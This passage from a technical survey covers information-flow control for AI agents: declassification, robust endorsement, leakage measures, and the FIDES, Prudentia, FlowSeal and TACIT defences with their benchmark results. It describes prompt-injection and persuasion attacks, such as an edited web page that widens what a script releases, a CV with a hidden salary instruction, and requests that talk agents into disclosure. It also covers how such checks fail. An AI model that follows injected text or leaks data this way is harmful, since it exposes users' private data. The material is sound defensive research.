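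Authentication and cryptography programs branch on secrets by design, so other software may contain fewer real implicit flows. But King and colleagues show both why a developer might switch off implicit-flow tracking and that doing so hides real leaks.

### Programs written to evade tracking

Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar argued in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (2008) that taint tracking is fairly robust when it protects honest software from outside attacks. But they found that malicious software designed to evade taint tracking could do so with simple techniques. Sarwar and colleagues (2013) tested this on TaintDroid with their own app, which got private data past the tracker on several versions of Android. They concluded that taint tracking can help developers examine their own software but cannot reliably contain a motivated attacker's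 code.

TaintBench's malicious apps do not establish how well current tools would cope with such an attacker, because Luo and colleagues had to exclude obfuscated apps, whose developers had disguised the code to make it hard to read. The recall figures therefore come from malware that people could still analyse by hand.

An error rate measured on ordinary software is an average over the flows its developers happened to write. Suppose a checker finds 95 of 100 accidental leaks and misses the five that use reflection. An attacker who knows this can use reflection every time, and the checker will miss nearly all of that attacker's leaks. Testing more ordinary programs would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it still would not measure how well the checker detects deliberate leaks.

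The rates for Android apps are therefore only a rough guide to short Python scripts that a language model writes from the user's request alone, and no guide to scripts that a prompt injection may have influenced. Instead of guessing where the data goes, a system can reject any script that uses reflection or calls a function without a library model. This will block some harmless scripts, but the language model can rewrite them, while private data can't be recalled once it has been sent to a stranger.

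## When may private data be released on purpose?

Even an error-free checker would reject the check-in script if the user's label let nobody else read her date of birth. The airline requires the date, and noninterference forbids any email that depends on it. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands list other useful programs that fail for the same reason. One is the password check mentioned earlier. Another publishes a company's average salary, which changes when one person's pay does.

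*Declassification* is a deliberate release of data below its confidentiality label. A reader list that already includes the airline is one way to decide on a release in advance, but it lets any script send the airline the date at any time. The alternative is to keep the strict label and mark the release in the program:

```python
released = declassify(dob, to=airline)
email.send(to=airline_desk, body=f"Date of birth: {released}")
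```

(To keep the examples short, `airline` here includes the mail provider.) Noninterference no longer holds for a program with such a line, so a checker needs another definition of what the program may reveal.

### Four limits on a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the many proposed definitions by what a program releases, who controls the release, where it happens and when. A policy that covers only one of these dimensions leaves obvious gaps:

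| Dimension | Policy for the check-in script | Leak that the policy still permits |
|---|---|---|
| What | Release only whether the user is an adult | The script tells a stranger |
| Who | Only code with the user's authority may release her data | Her own faulty script sends the airline her medical records |
| Where | Private data may leave only through the function `send_checkin` | The script passes her salary to that function |
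| When | Release data only after the user has confirmed the flight | After she confirms, the script sends everything |

A "what" policy can be a weaker form of noninterference. Write adult(d) for the answer to whether someone born on date d is an adult. If the public data is the same in both runs, the policy requires that for all dates d₁ and d₂,

adult(d₁) = adult(d₂) implies out(C, d₁) = out(C, d₂).

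A script that sends "adult" or "minor" satisfies this. Sending the year of birth would violate it, because the script would then send different emails for two adults born in 1980 and 1990.

Such a policy can permit more than its designer intended. For example, it might allow the release of a hash of the date of birth, a scrambled value that is hard to turn back into the original. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if no two secrets share a hash, the definition also accepts a program that releases the secret itself. This matters for a date of birth because anyone can hash all of the about 46,000 possible dates and look for the match.

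They also show how a "what" policy fails if it ignores who controls the release. A shop might let its log include four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose which four can learn the whole number from a few purchases.

"Where" can mean a place in the code, as in the table, or a step between labels, so that private data can become public only by passing through a special declassifier level. "When" can mean an event, such as a payment, or the time an attacker would need to compute the secret.

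A definition also must not let a permitted release hide a forbidden one. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a naive definition that compares two runs only if neither executes a `declassify` statement. Under this definition, a script could legitimately release the date of birth, then send the airline the user's salary, and still count as secure.

### Keeping outsiders from steering a release

An airline's page often lists the details that passengers must provide, so a model might write this:

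```python
body = ""
for field in required_fields(page):
    body += declassify(store.read(field), to=airline)
email.send(to=airline_desk, body=body)
```

The recipient is correct, but whoever edits the page decides what the script releases. Adding "salary" to the list is enough to obtain the user's salary.

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, proposed a condition that rules this out. A passive attacker only watches what a program sends, while an active attacker also changes untrusted data, such as the page. Declassification is *robust* if an active attacker can learn no more about the secrets than a passive one. Untrusted data must therefore not influence which data a program releases or whether it releases any.

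Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, express the condition as a comparison of four runs. Let A₁ and A₂ be two attacks, here two versions of the page, and let M₁ and M₂ be starting states that differ only in their secrets. In simplified form, the condition is

out(C, A₁, M₁) = out(C, A₁, M₂) implies out(C, A₂, M₁) = out(C, A₂, M₂).

Robustness requires that if one attack cannot tell two secrets apart, no other attack can. If two users differ only in salary, the airline receives the same email from both when the page asks for a date of birth, but different emails when it asks for a salary, so the script violates this condition. A compiler can enforce robustness without comparing runs by allowing `declassify` only when both the data and the program-counter label are trusted.

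Prompt injection makes this condition important for agents. If a model reads the page before it writes the script, every line of the script is untrusted, including any `declassify` the model wrote. A robust system would therefore not let the script release private data on its own.

Microsoft published a policy of this kind in 2026 for an agent that posts messages to Teams, its workplace chat service. Before each message, the policy checks whether the agent has taken in untrusted data, fetches the list of channel members and compares it with the people who may read the message:

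| Agent's context | May every member read the content? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes or no | Send |
| Untrusted | Yes | Send |
| Untrusted | No | Ask the user, listing the members who would gain access |

The first row allows a message to reach people outside the reader list without asking the user. Costa and colleagues justify such a rule by assuming that a release in a trusted context is intentional. That assumption is reasonable for attacks, but they acknowledge in the same paper that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted. Under this policy, an agent that has read only trusted files could post salaries to the wrong channel. Enforcing the reader list in every context would catch the mistake, but it would also block more messages or require more questions to the user.

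### Endorsing only what the sender could know

A script can still use the page's list of fields if it first *endorses* the list, which means treating this untrusted data as trusted from then on. It should do this only after a check, for instance that every field is on a short list the user has approved. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of trusting data after verifying its digital signature.

Endorsement is the counterpart of declassification for integrity, and it has its own dangers. Suppose people email the agent for a copy of the user's itinerary, and the agent sends it to anyone who knows her booking reference:

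```python
request = mailbox.latest()
claimed = request.reference or store.read("booking_reference")
if endorse(claimed) == store.read("booking_reference"):
    email.send(to=request.sender, body=declassify(itinerary, to=request.sender))
```

If the reference is missing, the second line fills it in from the private store, which the model may have added as a convenience. A stranger can now pass the check without knowing the reference, by leaving it out. Requiring an endorsement before untrusted data can influence a release would not prevent this, because the script has one.

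Cecchetti and colleagues found the same flaw in a program that checks passwords. The program endorses the user's untrusted guess because the guess has to influence the answer, but nothing stops faulty code from passing in the stored password as the guess. They propose *transparent endorsement*, which forbids a program to endorse information that its supposed provider could not have seen. In the itinerary script, `claimed` may contain a reference that the sender cannot read, so the checker rejects the endorsement.

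Their other example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice's bid has a strict label that prevents both her and Bob from reading it until both agree to release it. The rules still let Bob submit `alice_bid + 1`, because the result keeps the strict label. The auctioneer endorses this bid as Bob's own, and he wins by the smallest possible margin. Oddly, a less secret label fixes this. If only Alice can read her bid and only Bob can read his, the checker no longer lets data flow from her bid to his.

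*Nonmalleable information flow* combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a simpler definition based on this idea. In the paper, a mauler is an attacker, such as Bob, who changes untrusted data according to secrets he cannot see. A program is nonmalleable if a mauler can achieve only what an attacker without this ability could also achieve.

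### Measuring a leak in bits

Robustness limits who can influence a release but not how much information the program reveals. *Quantitative information flow* measures that amount in bits, and noninterference is the case where it is zero.

Suppose a stranger may make one guess at a four-digit PIN, all 10,000 values are equally likely, and a program answers "yes" or "no". One measure uses *Shannon entropy*, the average uncertainty about a value, defined as −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each value x. For the PIN this comes to log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. If a program's output depends only on the secret, the leak equals the entropy of the output. The answer is "yes" once in 10,000 cases, so the leak is

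(1/10,000) × log₂ 10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × log₂(10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

This number is an average. Once in 10,000 cases the stranger learns all 13.3 bits, and otherwise he learns almost nothing.

*Min-entropy leakage* instead compares the stranger's best chance of naming the PIN in one try before and after he sees the answer. Beforehand the chance is 1/10,000. Afterwards he either knows the PIN or picks one of the 9,999 remaining values, so his chance is

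1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × (1/9,999) = 2/10,000.

The stranger's chance of guessing the PIN has doubled, so the leak is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His chance is still tiny, and he does not necessarily know any particular binary digit of the PIN.

Geoffrey Smith argued for the second measure in 2009, in pages that Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces. His objection to Shannon entropy was that it says little about whether an attacker can guess a secret. He compared two programs, shown here for a random 64-bit key:

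| Program | Shannon leak | Min-entropy leak | Chance of then guessing the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the key if it is divisible by 8, otherwise publishes 1 | 8.2 bits | 61 bits | About 1 in 8 |
| Always publishes the last 9 bits of the key | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The second program leaks slightly more by Shannon's measure, although its key remains practically impossible to guess. The first program reveals the entire key one time in eight, and the min-entropy figure reflects this.

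Smith acknowledged that one number cannot describe every threat. A program that always publishes all but the last three bits of the key also leaks 61 bits. It is more dangerous than the program that sometimes publishes the whole key if the attacker may guess several times. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the program that sometimes publishes the whole key may be worse, because the attacker can wait until he is certain. Aarhus University's slides call min-entropy the current consensus, while *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate between the two measures.

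A single min-entropy figure doesn't measure how much repeated questions can reveal. Suppose the program instead tells the stranger whether the PIN is at least 5,000. This answer also doubles his chance of naming the PIN, so it leaks 1 bit. But if he can keep choosing new thresholds, each answer can halve the remaining range, and 14 answers are enough to identify any PIN. Guessing one PIN at a time could take him 9,999 tries. Shannon's measure does distinguish between the two first questions, assigning 1 bit to the threshold question and 0.0015 bits to the single guess.

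In the same way, two averages that each seem harmless can together reveal one person's exact salary. Suppose ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and after one leaves, the remaining nine earn 49,000 on average. The person who left earned 500,000 − 441,000 = 59,000.

A limit on leakage therefore has to cover the whole series of answers, including those from different scripts. For a PIN, the usual limit is a few attempts, which Smith's analysis supports. The probability that m guesses succeed is at most m times that of the best single guess, so three guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed at most 3 times in 10,000. A script that a model writes anew for each task doesn't keep a count of earlier attempts, so the system running it must. Costa and colleagues also use size limits to decide whether to release a model's short answers.

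### Who should decide

In ordinary software, developers decide what private data to release when they write `declassify` statements, and a reviewer can check those statements. Kanniwadi and Myers prove, for a small programming language, that if a program passes their checker, an attacker can achieve no more against it than a weaker attacker who interacts only with its declassifications and endorsements, so a reviewer can concentrate on those lines.

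If a checker rejects a script written by a model, the model might add `declassify` until the script passes. Release statements are safer in tools that people have written and reviewed, such as a `send_checkin` function that accepts only a date of birth and a booking reference. Generated code could call the function but not declassify anything itself.

The data may belong to someone other than the agent's user. In Microsoft's example of the sales preview, Priya sent the figures to Alex, and Alex's agent may ask him whether Marco can see them. Alex can approve the release even if Priya would object. Under Myers and Liskov's labels with owners, his approval could not remove her policy. *Decentralized Robustness*, by Chong and Myers, extends robust declassification to such cases. Earlier definitions assumed a single attacker, but theirs covers people who distrust one another and may each distrust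 different parties. This protects Priya better, but the agent must then get her consent or find a rule she set earlier.

The advantage of asking the user at the moment of sharing is that she knows what she is trying to do, but people stop reading questions that appear too often. Microsoft writes that requiring approval for every consequential action scales poorly and makes users less vigilant. Costa and colleagues warn that attackers can also talk users into approving a harmful action. Microsoft's remedy is to ask only when someone would gain new access, and to show who that person is and where any untrusted data came from. Storing the user's earlier answers can further reduce the number of questions.

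No single party can make every release decision well. Owners can set outer limits in advance, and developers can build narrow functions for common releases. The user then decides only the unusual cases, which should be few enough for her to read each question.

### The norms of a setting

Most of these policies are still mainly about who may receive a piece of data. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that this is too narrow a view of privacy. Under her theory, *contextual integrity*, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Such a norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or because the law requires it.

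Suppose two emails to the same airline both contain the user's date of birth. One is for check-in. The other is a complaint about lost luggage, and the agent added the date because it was in the store. The sender, recipient, subject and data type are the same in both, and a reader list allows both. But passengers expect to give an airline their date of birth for a security check, not with a complaint. These norms can also allow a flow that a reader list would forbid, such as giving a traveller's medical details to a doctor during an emergency on board.

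Labels can express some of this. A label on `dob` could record whose date it is and what type of data it is, and let the airline read it only for check-in and only before departure. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a scheme by Chong and Myers that attaches such conditions to a variable and requires a program to meet them before each release. If a script combines two pieces of data, the result may serve only the purposes that both labels permit, and only people on both reader lists may read it.

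The purpose of a release is the hardest part to encode. Sabelfeld and Sands considered "why" as a further dimension but left it out because, they argued, the reasons for a release belong to an application's design and not to its code. This separation is less clear with an agent, because the user states her purpose in the request before the model writes the code. A system could attach the purpose "check-in" to the whole task and compare it with the labels at each sink. The purpose would have to come from the user's own words, because a malicious page could lead the model to describe any email as part of checking in. Labels in the user's system also cannot stop the airline from later using her date of birth for advertising, even if the terms on which she shared it forbid that.

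## What happens to labels when a language model reads the data?

The rules so far join the labels of all the values a computation used, so a checker has to know which values those were. For an ordinary program, it can find them by reading the code or by following the program as it runs. But if an agent gives a language model the user's date of birth and a web page and asks it to write an email, no line of code shows which of the two went into the email.

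### Why every input counts

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most models are transformers, in which information moves from one token's position to another only through a step called *attention*, according to Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*. At each position, the model gives every token up to that point a score s and turns the scores into weights:

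weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

It then mixes the information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The exponential function is never zero, so in an ordinary attention layer every earlier token has some influence. If three tokens have scores of 6, 2 and −4, their weights are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.004%. A model has many such layers, and each token it writes becomes an input for the next one, so a small influence can spread.

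A small weight doesn't show that an input was irrelevant. When two possible next words are almost tied, a slight influence can decide between them. Xu and colleagues prove that an input with a small weight can still determine the output. Therefore, only the join of the labels of everything in the prompt is certain to be strict enough for the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem, and says that designers can currently assume nothing more precise than this join.

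### Label creep in three steps

Suppose the user asks an agent to check her in and tell her hotel that she will arrive at eleven. This agent makes one tool call at a time instead of writing a script, and the model rereads the whole conversation before each call. The conversation therefore has one label, which can only get stricter, like the floating label in LIO.

| Step | Who may read the conversation afterwards | Trust |
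|---|---|---|
| User makes the request | anyone | trusted |
| 1. Agent reads her date of birth | user, airline, mail provider | trusted |
| 2. Agent fetches the airline's page | user, airline, mail provider | untrusted |
| 3. Agent tries to email the hotel "Arriving at eleven" | (blocked) | (blocked) |

The email contains nothing private and nothing from the web page. A confidentiality check still stops it because the hotel is not a permitted reader, and an integrity check stops it because the model had read untrusted text. In a script, "Arriving at eleven" would be a constant with a public label, and the email would go out.

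### Hiding data from the planner

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to keep restricted data out of the conversation. The model that chooses the tool calls is called the planner, and ordinary code carries out its choices. A tool call goes through these steps:

1. The planner proposes a call. Its arguments can be text or the names of variables whose contents it has never seen.
2. The code replaces each name with the stored value, which keeps its own label.
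3. The code checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the tool's policy, and refuses the call if they don't comply.
4. The tool runs, and the code labels the result with the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Separate fields can have separate labels, so an email's timestamp can be trusted even if its text is not.
5. If a field's label is stricter than the conversation's, the code puts the field in a new variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

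In the hotel example, the date of birth becomes `#dob` and the airline's page becomes `#page`. The conversation stays public and trusted, so the email to the hotel goes out. The planner can still put `#dob` in the email to the airline, and the system then checks who may read `#dob`.

FIDES has two basic policies. One permits an action with consequences only if the planner chose it in a trusted context. The other permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. A policy can also apply different rules to different arguments of the same tool. For example, it can require a trusted recipient but let the message include text from an untrusted web page.

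When the planner needs information from inside a variable, FIDES uses the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A second, *quarantined model* may read the restricted data but cannot call any tools. The planner might use it to find the check-in address in `#page`, and FIDES would put the answer in another variable, `#address`, with a label at least as strict as the page's. Text on the page could still cause the quarantined model to return an advertiser's address. But the text could not make the agent call a tool, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block `#address`.

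### Answers with a limited size

Some answers determine what the agent should do next, such as whether the airline accepts check-in by email at all. The planner can open a variable to find out, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. FIDES lessens this problem by having the quarantined model answer in a fixed format. It enforces the format with *constrained decoding*, which lets a model produce only tokens that fit.

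The format becomes part of the answer's label. FIDES orders formats by how much information they can carry:

boolean → choice from a list → string.

A boolean carries at most 1 bit and a choice from three options at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while a string has no fixed limit. A policy can let the planner act on an untrusted "yes" but not on an untrusted paragraph, because a "yes" is too short to contain an injected instruction. For private data, restricting the output to a boolean or a few options makes it a small declassification, since each answer reveals at most a bit or two.

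However, this ordering does not reflect the number of answers. The join of two boolean labels is still a boolean label, although the two answers together can carry 2 bits. A policy that releases booleans computed from private data must therefore also limit how many it releases, just as a system limits guesses at a PIN.

FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, because Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive for agents. A system can be stricter if the agent writes its whole plan in advance. *SPA* (2026) describes a checker that goes through such a plan step by step with a program-counter label. The checker allows a tool call only if the join of that label and the labels of the call's inputs satisfies the tool's policy.

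### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 36 attack tasks, which it hides as prompt injections in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, so the completion rates are out of date as a guide to what current models can do. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

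| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The basic agent with checks has one label for the whole conversation, and its results show how much label creep can reduce task completion. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average. It did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, partly because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so the checks hardly affected the basic agent. GPT-4o also often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points.

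A better model cannot fix every failure. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy exists to stop agents from acting on untrusted instructions, so it blocks these tasks even when the file is harmless.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers reviewed the results by hand and excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged or that the policy allowed. This result depends on unusually good labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Nobody deploying an agent would have a list of the fields attackers will use. The test is also weak evidence about privacy, because the tested version used only integrity labels to decide which data to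 hide. It also did not use constrained decoding.

### Planners that know the policy

FIDES's planner isn't given the policies that the code enforces, so it may open a variable it doesn't need and then have its next call blocked. In February 2026, a team that included most of FIDES's designers published *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES that takes labels into account. Each tool's description now includes its policy, and the planner keeps track of the conversation's label. Before it opens a variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

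Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the contents of a variable. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, and each item requires an action with consequences. If the user endorses the email, she answers one question. Otherwise, the agent opens it as untrusted and she has to approve each of the ten actions.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for private data. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each call separately. Endorsement therefore reduces how often the user is asked about untrusted instructions, but not how often they are asked where private data may go.

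They compared the two designs on AgentDojo by how many tasks the agent completed without any human approval, and by how many approvals all its completed tasks required in total:

| Model | Completed without approval: FIDES | Completed without approval: Prudentia | Approvals: FIDES | Approvals: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
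| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The numbers are averages over five runs. Prudentia helped the three reasoning models, most of all GPT-5, but made GPT-4o worse on both measures. A weak planner takes more of the user's time but does not weaken the checks, because the same code still examines every call. The approval counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every harmless request and would reject every malicious one. The second assumption is optimistic for a user who has just approved several requests in a row.

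Prudentia stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, and needed no approvals. Attacks on the basic agent succeeded 14.6% to 61.1% of the time, depending on the model and the website. WASP is a much easier test than AgentDojo because its only user tasks are to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the planner to read any hidden text.

### Can a label be less strict than the join?

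Hiding data from the model postpones the problem, but once the model reads something restricted, its output still gets the join of the labels on all its inputs. Several groups have tried to identify which inputs affected the output, so that the labels of the others can be left out.

Shoaib Siddiqui and colleagues proposed one method in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system looks for a subset of the messages that leads to a similar answer, then runs the model again on that subset alone. In the hotel example, the user's request is enough to produce "Arriving at eleven", so the new answer can be labeled public. The guarantee against explicit flows still holds because the second run never receives the date of birth and so cannot copy it. An implicit flow can remain, however, if the choice of subset depends on the contents of the private messages, in which case the answer may reveal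 something about them.

RTBAS, a 2025 design by Peter Zhong and colleagues, estimates which inputs matter by using either the model's attention weights or another language model's output. Xu and colleagues include RTBAS among the methods that offer no guarantee about how often they miss a real flow in a given call.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, Columbia University, 2026) measures influence in bits. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. The paper's method, Geometric Information Flow, estimates how much the model's next token would reveal about small random changes to the numbers for one passage of the prompt. In the paper's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to recommend him at a salary of $200,000. The measured flow into the recommendation was 82 bits from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the remaining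 text.

Let J describe how changes to the passage affect the model's internal state, W how that state affects the score of each possible next token, and F how sensitive the resulting probabilities are. With τ for the size of the changes and I for the identity matrix, the measure is

½ log det(I + τM), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

Štorek and colleagues prove that the true flow cannot exceed this amount by more than an error that shrinks faster than τ. The guarantee therefore covers only tiny changes around one particular prompt, which excludes a change such as replacing a birth year of 1990 with 2012.

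The measure can also be close to zero when a private value fully determines the answer. If a model chooses between "adult" and "minor" and assigns probability p to its choice, the entries of F have size p(1 − p). That is 0.25 if the model is undecided, but only about 0.001 if p is 99.9%. So the measured flow is almost zero when a model reads the date of birth and is almost certain that the user is a minor. Xu and colleagues found that such confident answers are common in real programs. The Columbia method found nearly all the harmful flows in tests on three agent benchmarks, so it is a promising detector but not a safe replacement for the join.

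*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes soft labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. Soft labels don't yet provide a guarantee. A policy would have to set a threshold, and a limit of a few bits per message would not protect a date of birth for long, because it contains only about 15.5 bits.

Sightline, the tool by Xu and colleagues, is for ordinary programs that call a language model. Such a program might insert `page` and `dob` into a prompt and store the answer. Sightline, which was trained on labelled examples, identifies which inserted values the model used in its answer, so that a taint analysis can continue past the call. In calls from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, only 12–14% of the inserted values did not reach the output. The full join is thus correct for most values in a single call, and label creep becomes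 serious mainly when an agent makes many calls in a row.

Sightline offers a statistical guarantee instead of soundness. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate, such as 1%, and the tool uses labelled calls to set a threshold that meets it. At that setting, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the false flows that the full join would report. The guarantee holds on average, and only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It does not cover attacks, because someone who plants text on a web page can deliberately create an unusual call. In one test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past an integrity policy. This result is encouraging, but it does not prove that the tool would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

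### A check on every outgoing call

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) keeps the strict labels but lets a separate model make exceptions. It studies outsiders who talk an agent into disclosing someone's private data through ordinary requests, without prompt injection, for instance by presenting the disclosure as routine shared work. Defences that rely on instructions in the agent's prompt often fail because the agent doesn't recognise that it is being asked to disclose anything.

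The FlowSeal system starts from a store of protected records, each with its owner and permitted recipients. Code outside the model intercepts every tool call and logs which of them the agent has read. When the agent tries to write or share something, the code looks up the destination. It allows messages to trusted recipients and always blocks those to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it sends the protected records and the proposed message to a separate language model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". This checker is not given the conversation in which the outsider made the request.

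Shim and colleagues prove that no protected data reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". The code guarantees that the check runs, but the result still depends on a model's judgement. When they replaced the checker with one that always answered "safe", the leak rate in one type of attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When the checker always answered "blocked", the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

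With the real checker, three new types of attack extracted only 0.5% to 2.3% of the sensitive items from an agent with FlowSeal, compared with 43.8% to 75.6% from one with a detailed set of privacy instructions. The agent with FlowSeal still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the other defences. But in tests where the data's owner would have agreed to a request, it shared only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often.

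According to Costa and colleagues, the language model in FIDES proposes a tool call, and ordinary code compares the labels with the policy before the call runs. A persuasive request can change what the model proposes, but not the labels or the result of the comparison. This contradicts the claim by Shim and colleagues that the model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES, which would make it vulnerable to the same attacks. FlowSeal's final decision, however, can depend on a language model. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES because they considered its purpose different and could not connect it to their benchmark.

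FIDES may still be vulnerable to some of these attacks for other reasons. An outsider can learn private facts from which actions an agent takes, which explicit secrecy does not prevent. The policies Microsoft's researchers used on AgentDojo also make the same exception for trusted contexts as Microsoft's Teams policy, so a dishonest colleague could leak the data if the system labels his message as trusted.

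## Can a programming language make generated code unable to leak?

FIDES and FlowSeal let an agent propose any tool call, then decide whether it may run. Another approach is to have the model write in a language whose compiler rejects scripts that leak data. Jif does this with labels in its types. Three designs from 2026 get a similar effect from features of the general-purpose languages Scala and Haskell.

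### Permission as a value

In most languages, any line of a program can open a file or contact a website by calling a library function. In a capability-safe language, code can do these things only if it has a value called a *capability*, which it cannot create for itself. For example, a function cannot send email unless it has received the capability for the mail service.

Older capability systems, such as the Hydra operating system of the 1970s, checked capabilities only while a program ran. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use Scala 3, whose compiler can also track them in advance through an optional feature called *capture checking*. The type of each value then includes a *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that the value might use. If `email` is the capability for the mail service, a function that emails a piece of text has the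 type

`String ->{email} Unit`.

A function that takes text, returns nothing and may use `email` has `email` in its capture set. A function that only counts letters has the type `String -> Int`. Its capture set is empty, so it is *pure*, which means it cannot send, print or save anything. The compiler infers most capture sets, so programmers rarely have to write them.

A script can't conceal a capability by putting it inside another object. *Scoped Capabilities for Polymorphic Effects* (2022), an early account of capture checking, gives the example of a logger that keeps a reference to the file system, which therefore appears in the logger's type. A script also can't keep a capability beyond the block of code it was granted for. If it receives file access for one block and tries to return a function that still uses the files, the compiler rejects the code.

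### A wrapper for the date of birth

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, an MCP server that compiles and runs Scala code submitted by an agent. When the code reads a private file, it gets the contents in a wrapper called `Classified` and cannot take them out. It can only pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and puts the result in a new wrapper.

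In TACIT, the age check from the check-in errand might look like this:

```scala
val note = requestFileSystem("private") {
  val dob = readClassified("private/date_of_birth.txt")
  dob.map(d => if d.take(4).toInt > 2008 then "minor" else "adult")
}
println(note)
```

The compiler accepts this because the function inside `map` only works out a word. The block can return the result because a wrapped word carries no file access. But the compiler would reject this line inside the block:

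```scala
dob.map(d => email.send(stranger, d))
```

This function's type is `String ->{email} Unit`, but `map` requires an empty capture set, so the compiler reports an error before any of the script runs. For the same reason, the compiler in TACIT's tests rejected code that tried to print a private API key or write classified text to an ordinary file handle.

The wrapper also blocks implicit flows. `note` contains one of two fixed words, but it stays wrapped because the script computed it from the date of birth. The script cannot branch on the date outside `map`, because the comparison gives a wrapped Boolean and an `if` requires an ordinary Boolean. The date therefore cannot determine whether the script emails a stranger. Branches inside `map` can affect only the wrapped result and side channels such as timing and endless loops.

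Crashes need separate treatment because a function could reveal that someone is a minor by crashing only for minors. TACIT catches the error and hides its details, but this also makes honest mistakes hard to notice. In their instructions for one test, Odersky and colleagues warn the model that after such a crash, the script appears to have succeeded but the user sees an empty result.

A bigger limitation is that the compiler would reject the check-in email to the airline just as it rejects one to the stranger, because `Classified` has no list of permitted readers. The `reveal` method can unwrap the data, but it requires a permission that the agent lacks. To make check-in possible, a programmer would have to add a library function, such as `sendCheckin`, that takes the wrapped date and sends it only to the airline. Odersky and colleagues consider the library the natural place for such releases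 but leave them to future work. With `sendCheckin` in place, the types would guarantee that the date leaves only through that function, and the user would have to trust whoever wrote it.

### What surrounds the wrapper

Ordinary Scala has features that can make the compiler lose track of a capability, such as reflection and casts (instructions to treat a value as having another type). TACIT compiles agents' code in *safe mode*, which forbids both. Safe mode also limits the code to libraries that follow the same rules or that a programmer has marked as safe after checking them by other means. Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation calls the forbidden features essential in some situations but says they should not be available in agent-generated code.

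TACIT sends printed output to both the user's terminal and the model that wrote the script. At `println(note)`, the terminal shows "adult", but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. The model can still use `note` in its next script if both run in the same session, because the session keeps the wrapped value in memory between turns.

Some tasks require a model to read the private text, for example to summarise a medical letter. For these, TACIT has a `chat` function that passes the wrapped text to a second, trusted model on the user's own system and wraps the answer. The compiler can check that `chat` uses no capabilities, but not that the service behind it does not retain the text. Even if the model that writes the code is entirely hostile, the user only has to trust the compiler, the library, the runtime and this local model.

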